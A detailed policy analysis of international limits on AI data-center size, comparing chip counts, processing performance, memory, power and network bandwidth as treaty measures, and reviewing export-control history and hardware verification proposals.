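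Nobody knows how many clusters exceed 16 H100-equivalents. A separate database from Epoch AI lists over 500 clusters and supercomputers, nearly all of which must be above that size, but there could be far more small clusters. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the world's supply in January at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, enough for over 900,000 clusters of 16. The supply has grown since then, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been rising about 2.5-fold a year.

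### A limit at today's largest site, or at a tenth of it

If negotiators set the limit at Colossus 2's present size, 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, no existing site would exceed it. Colossus 2 would be the first to do so, around February 2027, when Epoch AI expects SpaceXAI to complete a third building and bring the site to 1,824,000. If builders keep to their plans, at least eight sites would exceed the limit by the end of 2028, including Hyperion, Stargate UAE and Fairwater Wisconsin.

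A limit set at a tenth of that, or 147,500, would apply to about 18 existing sites, or about 25 if the expansions due since June finished on schedule. All but one of the 18 are in the United States, and none is in China. Epoch AI puts Meta's site in Aiken at 147,000, so a small revision could move it above the limit.

If the record keeps doubling every seven months, the largest site will be ten times its present size in 23 months. A treaty that set its limit at today's record but took two years to enter into force would then affect sites about as much as a limit at a tenth of the record would today. If growth slows, as the sites under construction suggest it might, it would take a longer delay to have this effect. Negotiators should still choose a limit with the date of entry into force in mind, because many sites that comply today will exceed it by then.

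### Exempting, freezing or shrinking existing sites

Unless the limit is as high as the largest site, the agreement has to settle what happens to the sites already above it. There are three options:

- **Exempting** them means that the limit applies only to new sites.
- **Freezing** them lets them keep the size they had on a certain date but not grow.
- **Shrinking** them means that owners must remove chips until the site complies.

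Exempting existing sites would cause the least disruption, but it would reward whoever builds fastest before the deadline. Colossus 2 went from 239 MW to 1,246 MW in about 13 months, less time than most treaties take to negotiate. The agreement would also have to say whether a half-finished campus counts as an existing site. If it does, the exemption could cover 35.7 GW at the sites Globaia charts, instead of 13.3 GW. If the limit were a tenth of today's record, SpaceXAI could keep a site ten times larger than any China could build from then on, and it's hard to see why China would agree to that.

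A freeze avoids the race if it is dated to the day talks begin, or earlier. American companies would keep their lead, but the gap in the size of single sites would stop widening. The main difficulty is setting the baseline. Estimates are too unreliable for a legal limit, since they can fall by almost half in a week, as Wuhu's did, so owners would have to declare their chips and let inspectors count them. A freeze on megawatts alone would let a site's computing power keep growing, because owners could replace their chips with newer ones that do more operations per watt.

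Shrinking is the only option that would bring every site within the limit. To shrink to a tenth of its size, Colossus 2 would have to give up about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or about 525,000 GB300s in 7,300 racks. The agreement would need to specify where these chips go. Unless it required SpaceXAI to store or destroy them, the company could spread them over nine more sites of the permitted size without losing any computing power. The emptied halls would keep their cooling and power supply, so the company could refill them quickly if the agreement collapsed. Owners would also strongly oppose shrinking their sites because of how much they spent on them. Colossus 2 cost about $47 billion, at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI assumes.

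If the limit is well below the size of today's largest site, the most workable option is probably a freeze dated from the start of talks, followed by staged reductions. This removes the incentive to build quickly during negotiations and gives inspectors time to count the chips before anyone has to move them.

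## What should a limit count: chips, computing speed, memory, electricity or land?

Inspectors can count the chips at a site, but they can't work out from the count alone what the site can train. Negotiators would want to limit a quantity that reflects what a site can train, that other governments can check, that owners can't easily game, and that keeps its meaning as hardware improves, but no candidate meets all four criteria.

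### Chip counts

A limit on the number of chips is the simplest to write and to check. Accelerators have model names and often serial numbers, so an inspector can compare the chips in the racks with the owner's register.

The problem is that chips differ so much in speed. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, works out how many chips of each type fit under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents in 16-bit arithmetic:

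| Chip | Number that fits | Their total memory |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| NVIDIA GH200 | 16 | 2,304 GB |
| Google TPU v6e | 17 | 544 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 26 | 3,328 GB |
| Huawei Ascend 910B | 49 | 3,136 GB |
| NVIDIA A100 (80 GB) | 50 | 4,000 GB |
| Google TPU v5e | 80 | 1,280 GB |

A limit on the number of chips would treat a site with 100,000 TPU v5e chips the same as a site with 100,000 GB300s, even though the first reaches about 20 exaFLOP/s and the second reaches 250.

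A limit on the number of chips would allow more computing each year as chips get faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* measured 1.6-fold annual growth in speed per chip, and at that rate the same number of new chips would do 6.6 times as much work after four years. The limit would also give owners more reason to buy the fastest chips, since every chip would count equally toward it.

A limit on the number of chips is easy to game because manufacturers decide what to sell as one chip. Huawei's 910C is nearly twice as fast as the 910B because it combines two processors in one package. A treaty could count pieces of silicon instead of packages, but the pieces also differ in size and speed.

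A limit on the number of chips would also have to define which chips count. Scher and colleagues see no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips. They avoid having to draw one by adding up the computing speed of any chips that an owner could set up to train or run AI.

### Computing speed

American export rules measure AI chips in Total Processing Performance (TPP), and the MIRI draft has adopted the unit. The formula is:

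TPP = 2 × non-sparse MacTOPS × bit length

One MacTOPS is a trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and these operations make up most of the work in training. The formula counts each one twice because it includes a multiplication and an addition. "Non-sparse" means that the formula uses the chip's dense speed. The bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip multiplies.

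For an H100 the calculation goes as follows:

- In 16-bit arithmetic the chip performs 989 trillion operations per second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates.
- 2 × 494.5 × 16 gives a TPP of 15,824. (Rounding the speed up to 990 trillion gives 15,840, the other figure in use.)
- In 8-bit arithmetic it performs 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, and 2 × 989.5 × 8 gives 15,832, almost the same.

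A site's total processing performance (TPP) is the sum of the TPP of its chips. American regulations already tell export license applicants to add up the TPP of each integrated circuit, according to CustomsMobile's copy, last checked in August 2026. To calculate a site's total, an inspector would need only the number of chips of each model and the manufacturer's specifications.

Whether a site complies with a limit on computing speed can depend on the bit length at which speed is measured. The 100 MW site described earlier has 32,000 GB300s. NVIDIA publishes a dense 4-bit speed of 15,000 trillion operations per second for each chip, six times its 16-bit speed.

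| Arithmetic | Site speed | TPP per chip | H100-equivalents by TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 79 exaFLOP/s | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 8-bit | 159 exaFLOP/s | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| 4-bit | 476 exaFLOP/s | 60,000 | 120,000 |

Under a limit of 10²⁰ operations per second, this site would be legal if its speed were measured in 16-bit arithmetic but illegal if it were measured in 8-bit. TPP removes most of this discrepancy by giving operations on shorter numbers less weight. Some remains because NVIDIA has sped up the shortest formats by more than the formula assumes.

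Negotiators could set one number format for everyone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* used 16-bit speed for its main results because 92% of the systems it analyzed support that format, but it acknowledges that this leaves out the gains from shorter formats. Developers mostly trained in 32-bit arithmetic until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit late in that decade and now seem to be moving to 8-bit. They rarely disclose which format they use, so a regulator might not notice that the chosen format had gone out of date.

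Scoring each chip in whichever format gives it the highest TPP would be safer. Scher and colleagues do something similar for training runs, counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, but their definition of an H100-equivalent has no such rule. Using the highest score would overstate what a site can do if nobody trains in 4-bit arithmetic, but overstating it is more cautious than understating it.

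In 2006, the United States replaced its formula for controlling computer exports with one based on 64-bit arithmetic, partly because short numbers inflated scores under the old formula, as the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains. Officials then considered 64-bit speed the most meaningful measure of a high-performance computer, but that measure would miss most of what an AI chip can do today.

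Computing speed tracks training capacity more closely than the other measures do, but it is a theoretical maximum. Large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of it, and a poor network lowers the share further. A limit should still count the full speed, because an owner can upgrade a poor network for an estimated 10–20% of the system's cost, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

Software also affects how much training a chip can do. SemiAnalysis judged AMD's MI300X less useful for large training runs than the H100, even though it is faster on paper. Chinese chips may have the same disadvantage. If so, a Chinese site could do less training than an American one with the same score, and China could reasonably object to equal limits.

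Manufacturers can also design chips that perform well but count for little under the limit. NVIDIA's H20, made for sale in China, has a seventh of the H100's raw speed but matches it on some inference tasks because it can move data in and out of memory very quickly. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents, measured by raw speed, would allow 112 H20s. This matters less for traditional training, but reinforcement learning depends heavily on inference, so such chips could be far more useful for it than their raw speed implies.

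### Memory

A model has to be in memory while the chips work on it. A model with 100 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 200 GB, at two bytes per parameter. Training needs much more memory than running the model, because the cluster must also store the latest correction to each parameter and running averages of earlier corrections.

In Rahman's examples, two clusters with the same computing speed can train models of different sizes. Sixteen H100s, with 1,280 GB of memory, can train a model of about 91 billion parameters, while 50 A100s, with 4,000 GB, can train one of about 250 billion. These figures imply that training takes about 14 to 16 bytes of memory per parameter. If a model is too big for the cluster, the owner has to split it between clusters or keep part of it in slower memory.

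A cluster's memory determines how large a model it can train, while its computing speed determines how long training takes. Rahman proposed that the MIRI draft also cover any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, however slow its chips are, and the current version does. An unmonitored cluster could now have at most 16 A100s, down from 50, or eight GH200s, down from 16. The limit for H100s is unchanged.

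Memory would be a poor choice as the only limit, because a cluster of very fast chips could train a model of the permitted size on far more data, or train many such models one after another. Scher and colleagues consider computing speed more important. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss a related measure, the rate at which chips read and write memory, which can show that a chip spends its time waiting for data. They would use it only for secondary checks, because it is too complex and variable to be a clear trigger.

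Inspectors can look up a chip's memory by its model number, but they can't see it from outside the building. Faster chips alone don't loosen a limit in gigabytes, but it does loosen when developers store parameters in fewer bits, since an 8-bit parameter takes half the space of a 16-bit one. Owners can also keep part of the model in the servers' ordinary memory, which the MIRI draft doesn't count, if they accept slower training.

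### Electricity

Electrical power is an attractive thing to limit because every chip needs it and using it leaves traces outside the building. But a fixed power limit allows more computing each year as chips become more efficient.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that 16-bit computing speed per watt in the leading systems rose 1.34-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.25 to 1.43). At that rate, a site with constant power does 3.2 times as much computing after four years, and a 100 MW limit that allows 80,000 H100-equivalents today would allow almost 260,000 by then. Measured in the fastest number format each chip supports, speed per watt rose 1.51-fold a year, or 5.2-fold over four years.

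Those data end in March 2025, but builders' current plans imply a similar rate. If owners finish the sites in Globaia's charts on schedule, average speed per watt across them will rise about 1.26-fold a year until January 2029, or 2.5-fold over four years. That average includes old chips, which owners under a power limit would have a strong reason to replace sooner. They could also run chips below top speed, which usually reduces power use by a larger percentage than it reduces computing speed.

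The treaty would have to choose between declared, installed and measured power. Declared power is whatever the owner reports, and owners don't all report the same thing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found reported figures for only 15% of systems, and some of those figures may cover just the IT equipment while others include cooling.

Installed power is the most power that the equipment can draw. The study estimated it from the chips' rated power, much as Epoch AI does, and its estimates closely matched the figures that owners had reported.

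Measured power is the draw that a meter records. Where the researchers had both figures, peak power averaged 1.5 times the mean draw, so a site that averages 100 MW might be able to draw 150 MW. An owner could keep spare chips switched off until they were needed for a banned training run. A meter on the grid connection would also miss power from gas turbines on the campus.

Installed power is the best of the three for a legal maximum, because it includes capacity the owner isn't using now but could start using at short notice. Meter readings would then be a check on the owner's declaration.

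None of the three can distinguish AI from other computing. A data center full of ordinary servers could exceed a power limit without being able to train a large AI model. The MIRI draft would make the distinction easier by asking states to avoid putting AI chips in the same facilities as unrelated hardware. However, the draft acknowledges that this may not be worth the inconvenience, because companies often house the two together.

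### Land and building size

The 32,000 GB300s in a 100 MW site fill about 440 racks, which alone would fit on a tennis court. Aisles, pumps and electrical equipment take up many times that area, but the amount depends on the design. A company short of land can also build upward, as Microsoft's two-story building in Atlanta shows.

A limit on floor area would also have to allow for ordinary data centers, whose owners could use 14 times as much power in the same space by switching to GB300 racks. Each denser generation of racks would loosen the limit further.

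Building size can reveal plans for a large site, and it sets a rough upper bound on what fits inside today. But it doesn't show whether the halls are full or what they contain. It would make sense as a reason to ask questions or send inspectors, but not as a limit.

### Where one site ends

Whatever the limit counts, the treaty has to say which chips belong to the same site. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* considers four boundaries: one building, one campus, everything within a fixed distance such as two or five miles, and any chips that can train a model together, however far apart.

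They chose the campus, mostly because of what outsiders can find out. Counting a single building would have left out chips with fast links to the building next door. A fixed distance requires a system's exact location, which they rarely knew, and public reports almost never describe the networks between systems. Even with the campus rule, they marked 20 entries as unclear. A fixed distance could work in a treaty if inspectors had declared coordinates.

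A 2022 American export rule defined a supercomputer as a system above a certain speed within 41,600 cubic feet, according to KPMG's summary. That volume equals a room about 17 meters square with a four-meter ceiling. A company could stay outside such a definition by spacing its racks farther apart.

Drafters of AI rules have used three phrases instead. Executive Order 14110 covered machines that were both "physically co-located" in one data center and "transitively connected" by a fast network. Transitively means that if A has a link to B and B has one to C, all three count together, even without a cable between A and C. The MIRI draft also uses co-location, but adds chips "networked to perform workloads together". Applied separately, the three phrases give different answers in the hard cases:

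| Case | Physically co-located | Transitively connected | Networked to perform workloads together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two buildings on one campus | Unclear | One site if a fast link joins them | One site if they share a task |
| Two owners in one building | One site | Two sites if their networks are separate | Two sites unless they share a task |
| Two campuses joined by fiber | Two sites | One site if the link is fast enough | One site if they share a task |

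"Co-located" could mean in the same room, the same building or the same business park. The MIRI draft gives the example of three servers in one building, which doesn't show whether servers in two buildings on one campus would count. A maximum distance in meters would settle the question.

If two companies rent space from the same landlord and install ten H100s each, their chips form a covered cluster under the MIRI draft, even if neither company knows about the other. This does little harm when the only consequence is an inspection. Under a ceiling, though, one tenant could use up the allowance and put its neighbor in breach. If each owner had its own allowance, a company could evade the ceiling by dividing its chips among subsidiaries. A ceiling would therefore have to count all chips under the same ultimate control, and inspectors would have to confirm that neighboring companies keep their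 networks separate.

A test based on co-location does not treat Microsoft's Atlanta and Wisconsin campuses, which are joined by fiber, as one site. A test based on transitive connection does, but it would also merge most of a large cloud company's sites around the world, because the company's own network joins them. The site limit would then become a limit on the whole company. Requiring a minimum bandwidth narrows the test, but that minimum has to be decided separately.

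The test of whether campuses work together comes closest to capturing what a treaty is meant to limit. It is also the least stable test, since two campuses can become one site when an engineer starts a computing job across both and separate again when the job ends. A cloud company that sends each customer's request to whichever campus is less busy might meet the test every day, so the treaty should probably apply the test only to training.

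A ceiling should probably count all chips within a fixed distance of each declared facility, whatever cables the owner has installed, because a network can be added later at little cost. The test of whether chips work together would then cover chips farther away. That test would be hard to enforce, but without it an owner could lawfully build two maximum-size sites and train on both.

### Who could revise the limit

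Any number in the treaty will need changing as algorithms improve. The United States has repeatedly revised its export controls on chips. In March 2002, eleven weeks after President Bush announced the change, it raised the speed up to which a license exception covered general-purpose microprocessors from 6,500 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), according to the Federal Register (2002). In October 2023, a year after first setting limits for AI chips, it replaced them with simpler ones (Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023).

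A single government can act that fast, but changing a treaty normally requires every party's consent. A treaty could instead let a smaller body change the numbers. Al Ramiah and colleagues point to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission update computation thresholds without full approval from Parliament. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and suggest such details may not belong in the main agreement. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, leaves the details of inspections to separate arrangements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

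The body would also need a way to choose the new number. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that meets regularly and uses a broad set of capability tests. If a new model matched an older one with less computation, the panel would lower the threshold. They want a large safety margin because the tests are still imprecise. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would also learn from the training runs they supervise how fast algorithms are improving.

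Washington loosened its rule in 2002, but a limit on AI sites would mostly need tightening, which is harder because owners will resist it. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can veto any change meant to last more than thirty days. If either vetoes a tighter limit, the old one stays and restricts less every year.

An agreement could reverse that default by lowering the limit every year unless the parties vote to stop the reductions. If computing speed per watt kept improving at its historical rate, a power limit would have to fall by about a quarter a year, from 100 MW to 31 MW in four years, to keep computing speed constant. A limit on computing speed would need to be adjusted for better algorithms but not for better hardware.

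The main limit should count computing speed, measured in TPP at the bit length that gives each chip its highest score. A second limit should count memory, to catch slow chips that can hold large models. Installed power is too imprecise a measure to replace either limit, but a state that can't yet get inspectors inside a site could use it as a warning sign.

| Quantity | Follows what can be trained | Ease of checking | Resistance to gaming | Holds as hardware improves |
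|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Poorly, since 6 to 80 chips can have the same speed | Easy inside the site | Low: buy faster chips or combine two in a package | Poorly: 6.6 times as much computing in four years |
| Computing speed (TPP) | Best, though software and networks matter | Needs the number and model of chips | Fairly high, except for chips like the H20 | Well, if the score covers new number formats |
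| Memory | Size of the model only | Needs the number and model of chips | Medium: shorter numbers, ordinary memory | Fairly well |
| Installed power | Roughly | Easiest to estimate from outside | Medium: more efficient chips | Poorly: about 2.5 to 3.2 times as much computing in four years |
| Land or floor area | Barely | Very easy | Low: denser racks, more stories | Poorly |

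## Can a limit on networking stop large training runs and spare inference?

A limit on computing speed or memory restricts both training and inference. A limit on networking might restrict training more than inference, because chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that serve users. Several researchers have therefore proposed letting large sites keep their chips but slowing the links between them.

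### What the chips send each other

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer sends the next a long list of numbers called activations. Developers divide this work among chips in four ways, and most large runs combine several of them.

- **Tensor parallelism** splits each layer across several chips. Each chip computes part of the result, and the chips must add up their parts at every layer before any of them can continue.
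- **Expert parallelism** suits models that contain many alternative subnetworks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so a token's activations travel to the chosen experts and back.
- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and different text to learn from. After each step the groups average their gradients, the corrections that each has calculated for every parameter.
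- **Pipeline parallelism** puts successive blocks of layers on different chips. A chip sends activations only to the chip that holds the next block.

The list runs from most bandwidth to least in typical runs. When eight chips share a layer, the usual method sends 28 copies of a token's activations between them per layer. Sending the token to eight experts and collecting the results takes 16 copies. A pipeline sends one copy at the end of each block, which may contain ten layers. Data parallelism is harder to rank because its traffic depends on the size of the model and the number of steps, so a developer can reduce it by processing more text in each step and so taking fewer steps.

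Developers choose their links accordingly. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects* (Madhavan, 2026) keeps tensor parallelism within a single server and spreads experts over a whole rack. Data-parallel groups can be farther apart.

### One training run in numbers

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 mostly on 16,384 H100 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) use this run in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* to estimate how much data crosses between groups of chips. They treat the 128 chips that hold one copy of the model as a pod, although only the eight chips in each server share the fastest links.

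Each step took about 6.2 seconds, during which a pod processed about 131,000 tokens. Meta split every layer over the eight chips of a server and spread the 126 layers over 16 servers. The traffic then works out as follows:

- **Between pods:** 405 billion gradients at two bytes each come to 810 GB. Each pod has to send that much every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second, and receive as much.
- **Inside a pod, tensor parallelism:** A token's activations take up 33 KB. With 28 copies per layer, 126 layers, and one pass forward through the model and one back, each token generates about 230 MB of traffic. The pod's total is about 4,900 GB per second.
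- **Inside a pod, pipeline parallelism:** Each token crosses 15 boundaries between servers in each direction, which adds about 21 GB per second.

Traffic inside the pod is therefore almost 40 times the traffic between pods. But even the traffic between pods is far more than inference needs. A pod that serves users takes in and sends out tokens, and 17 bits are enough to identify any token in Llama's vocabulary. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 chips can read 40,000 tokens per second, which requires 85 KB per second. Training traffic between pods is 1.5 million times as much.

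Ordinary differences in speed between networks are much smaller than this gap. The cloud company Fluidstack timed a job on 256 GPUs at 412 milliseconds per step inside one pod and 905 milliseconds when split across pods. A developer would lose about half the speed but could still finish the run. A limit meant to stop training has to make the links between pods thousands of times slower than a normal data center network.

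### Fixed sets

The fixed set that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe goes back to a 2024 proposal by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND to build such a limit into the chips. They wanted a technical way for the United States to export AI chips without enabling the buyer to assemble a supercomputer. A chip in a fixed set would communicate at full speed with an approved group of other chips and only slowly with everything else.

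They expected a fixed set to allow inference because a small group of chips can hold a complete model and answer requests without exchanging data with other groups. A large training run needs many such groups, which would have to send their gradients over the slow connection. A buyer with 100,000 chips in one building would have thousands of separate small machines.

The chip needs a way to recognize the other members of its set. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) suggests encrypting the links between components. If only the chips in one set hold the key to their fast traffic, a chip outside the set cannot take part. A regulator could use the same mechanism to confirm which chips worked together on a training run.

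Anyone who wants to build a bigger cluster will then target the key. O'Gara and colleagues say the hardware may have to withstand physical attacks by states, and they list tamper resistance as an open problem. The mechanism must also work with many chips and network layouts.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a set of reports on a secure processor that would control what an AI chip may do, aims for a design that developers can deploy by 2027. That date is a requirement for the design to be most useful, not a forecast. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, which recommends fixed sets as a condition for exports, warns that some of these mechanisms may take years to make secure.

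No AI chip on sale in late 2026 appears to enforce a fixed set. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in 2025, would require a different kind of chip security, which may include regular checks of a chip's location, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Anthropic already limits the data that can leave its systems, but to stop thieves from copying its models. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes inference sites with limited connectivity for the same purpose. These limits apply at a system's outer boundary, so the chips inside can still be used together for training.

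### Switches, cables and ports

Scher and Thiergart would put the limit in the network equipment instead, so that it could apply to chips already in use. Each pod would connect to the rest of the site through a switch with two settings, such as 400 gigabits per second and 1 megabit (125 KB) per second. Inspectors and cameras would confirm the setting without seeing the owner's code, models or data. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the system would take less than two years to develop.

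The main weakness of equipment limits is that a government could leave the treaty, replace the switches, and have a working training cluster again. But these limits are also easier to adjust. If the parties later agreed to allow a large training run, or if inference came to need bigger pods, they could change the network without making new chips.

Owners could also connect the pods in secret. Scher and Thiergart note that 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone connection, could be enough for a pod to take part in a training run. They suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Inspectors would also need to look inside the servers for undeclared wireless equipment.

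Counting ports or cables would be a poor substitute for limiting bandwidth. A GB300 rack needs 18 ports of 400 gigabits per second per GPU, while an ordinary eight-GPU server needs one or two per GPU, according to The Executive Brief's *Delos Data's Dan Daly tackles rack-scale networking with 36 OSFP ports*. A low limit on ports per chip would therefore ban the rack, which companies also use for inference, even if it weren't connected to other racks. A limit on cables between racks would loosen as network bandwidth grows. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) reports that this bandwidth has roughly doubled every two years.

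The limit also has to apply at the edge of each pod, and inspectors have to check that no cable bypasses it. Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that a monitoring device detects traffic at its own level of the network and traffic going higher, but can miss traffic that stays below. Similarly, throttling the switches at the top of a site's network would still allow training across the racks beneath them.

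Sarbakysh and Moskvin's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026) tested a limit on traffic between two servers with two A100s each. Training two small language models across the servers produced 2 to 3 GB of traffic per second, while answering text requests produced about 10 KB per second. Image generation peaked at 700 KB per second, and short videos used less bandwidth because they took longer to generate. A limit of 1 MB per second allowed all the inference and would have prevented the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

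The experiment supports the basic idea on a very small scale. The image test ran at one request every two seconds, and a busy rack would handle many more. The owner also controlled the software that measured the traffic, so Sarbakysh and Moskvin call their version "trivially spoofable". They say another developer, Amodo, has built a prototype that limits each server tray with a separate network processor, which would be harder to manipulate.

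At 1 megabit per second, loading Llama 3.1 405B into a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, for example every 48 hours, but a pod could also exchange training updates during those openings. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending models through a server, trusted by the inspectors, that checks what goes into the pod.

### The American bandwidth limit of 2022–2023

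The United States once regulated AI chips partly by their bandwidth. Its export rule of October 2022 required a license to sell a chip to China if the chip had a TPP of at least 4,800 and its links to other chips carried at least 600 GB per second, counting both directions. A chip below either threshold could be sold there without a license.

NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 GB per second. A month later, the company announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It was as fast as the A100 at AI arithmetic, but its links carried 400 GB per second. In 2023 NVIDIA did the same with the H100, whose links carry 900 GB per second. The Chinese version, the H800, had the H100's 16-bit speed, more than three times the threshold, but links of 400 GB per second.

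The change affected only the links between chips in the same server. Each H800 could still connect to other servers at 400 gigabits (50 GB) per second, as an H100 could. The rule therefore slowed the connections that matter most for tensor parallelism, but not those that join servers into a large cluster.

In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the bandwidth condition. A TPP of 4,800 was then enough to require a license, and some slower chips also needed one if they packed a lot of computing into a small area of silicon. The new rule stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

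Chinese companies kept the chips they had, and one of them, DeepSeek, said in its December 2024 technical report that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. The main phase of training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.66 million GPU-hours, or about 54 days. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, this phase used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the level at which the MIRI draft would prohibit training.

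DeepSeek's engineers adapted the run to the slower links. They trained without tensor parallelism, using expert, pipeline and data parallelism instead. They spread the experts over eight servers but sent each token to at most four, which reduced traffic between servers. They also scheduled the work so chips could calculate and communicate at the same time, and dedicated 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to moving data.

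Cutting the bandwidth of the links inside a server by more than half did not stop a capable developer from training a leading model. A chip maker can easily satisfy a threshold by reducing the one quantity the threshold measures. The Commerce Department had dropped the condition more than a year before DeepSeek's V3 came out, so the model's success cannot have been the reason.

The episode is much weaker evidence about fixed sets. An H800 could send 50 GB per second to another server, while Scher and Thiergart's limit of 125 KB per second for 128 chips leaves each chip about 1 KB per second, about fifty million times less. There was also no matching run on H100s to show how much time DeepSeek lost to the slower links, which may have been a good deal or almost none. DeepSeek might also have made many of the same changes on better hardware to save money.

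A limit on links inside the pod could even hurt inference more than training. The American think tank IFP estimates that Chinese labs using NVIDIA's H200 could match the top American supercomputers at a cost premium of about 50% for training, but one to five times for inference. The H200 usually comes in servers of eight, while the newer chips come in racks of 72. The chips also differ in other ways, so the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of networking, but it fits how companies now serve large models.

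### Serving models from whole racks

The case for a fixed set depends on one small group of chips being able to serve a model efficiently. That group has grown with mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek's report describes a setup whose smallest unit for generating V3's answers has 320 GPUs in 40 servers. A fixed set of 128 chips would have ruled out this setup, although the company could still have served V3 from fewer chips, but less efficiently.

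Racks with 72 closely linked chips make the problem easier. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the verification technology company Lucid Computing, uses one GB200 rack as a pod. The rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory, enough to hold a six-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with room left for users' requests. All the traffic among the model's experts then stays inside the rack.

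Such a rack needs a much higher limit than the 125 KB per second that Scher and Thiergart proposed in 2024. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 GPUs serving DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model the same size as V3, would exchange about 1.4 MB of text per second with the outside, 11 times that limit. Lucid Computing estimates that its rack would need 5 to 6 MB per second for text, including encryption and formatting, and 30 to 60 MB per second if users send many images. It recommends a limit of 1 gigabit (125 MB) per second, 1,000 times the 2024 proposal.

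The biggest difficulty comes from splitting inference between pods. Many operators process the user's prompt on one group of chips and generate the answer on another, because the two tasks strain the hardware differently. The first group must send the second its stored calculations for every token, known as the KV cache. The cache takes about 516 KB per token for Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek designed to keep the cache small. A rack of 72 GPUs, each processing 10,000 prompt tokens per second, would have to send 50 GB per second for V3. That is more than a third of what a pod sent per second during Llama's training.

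Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not include the KV cache in their experiment. A network limit would work only if operators kept both stages of inference, prefill and decode, in the same pod, and many would have to reorganize their systems to do so. Lucid Computing also asks for a router that sends each request to a random pod, so that operators can't use requests to pass training data between pods, and for tools such as web search to run outside the pods. With random routing, each request would have to include the whole conversation so far, because the next pod wouldn't have the cache.

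### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring system grades its answers, and a training step adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference, which can take most of the computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that network limits may not work for this kind of training and leave the question to future research.

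Pods could produce the answers without exceeding the limit, since they would send out only text. A separate group of chips would collect the answers, calculate the new parameters and send them back to the pods. A network limit would slow only that last transfer. At one byte per parameter, a new version of a 671-billion-parameter model would take 62 days to reach a pod at 1 megabit per second, eight days at 1 megabyte per second, and an hour and a half at 1 gigabit per second.

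If the pods could load a new model only once every 48 hours, a training run with 500 updates would take almost three years, although the developer could shorten it by collecting more answers before each update. The developer could also get around the limit with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A 1 GB LoRA update would arrive in 17 minutes at 1 MB per second and would be hard to tell from ordinary requests.

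Scher and Thiergart saw a related risk in synthetic data. If developers came to use most of their computing to generate text for a model to learn from, that part of training would be inference, and any limit designed to allow inference would allow it.

### Limits that could still separate the two

The table applies four possible limits to a pod. Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate that low-communication training, in which pods exchange compressed updates only occasionally, needs about 13 MB per second for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The last column assumes that text inference on a GB200 rack needs 6 MB per second. That figure comes from an analysis Lucid Computing had an AI model produce, and nobody has tested it on hardware.

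| Limit per pod, each direction | One exchange of all gradients (normally within 6.2 seconds) | Low-communication training | Text inference on one rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 KB per second | 75 days | About 100 times slower | 2% of full speed |
| 1 MB per second | 9 days | 13 times slower | 17% of full speed |
| 10 MB per second | 23 hours | 1.3 times slower | Full speed |
| 125 MB per second | 1.8 hours | Full speed | Full speed |

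All four limits would stop ordinary training across pods, but none of them both stops low-communication training and lets a rack serve text at full speed in the usual formats.

Operators could widen the gap by sending bare tokens. Lucid Computing estimates that its rack can read 450,000 tokens per second and write 100,000. At 17 bits per token, that is a little under 1 MB per second in and about 0.2 MB per second out. A limit of 1 MB per second in and 0.25 MB per second out would let the rack serve text at full speed but make low-communication training run about 50 times slower, because such training has to send as much as it receives. Pods that handle images or video would need higher limits and closer supervision.

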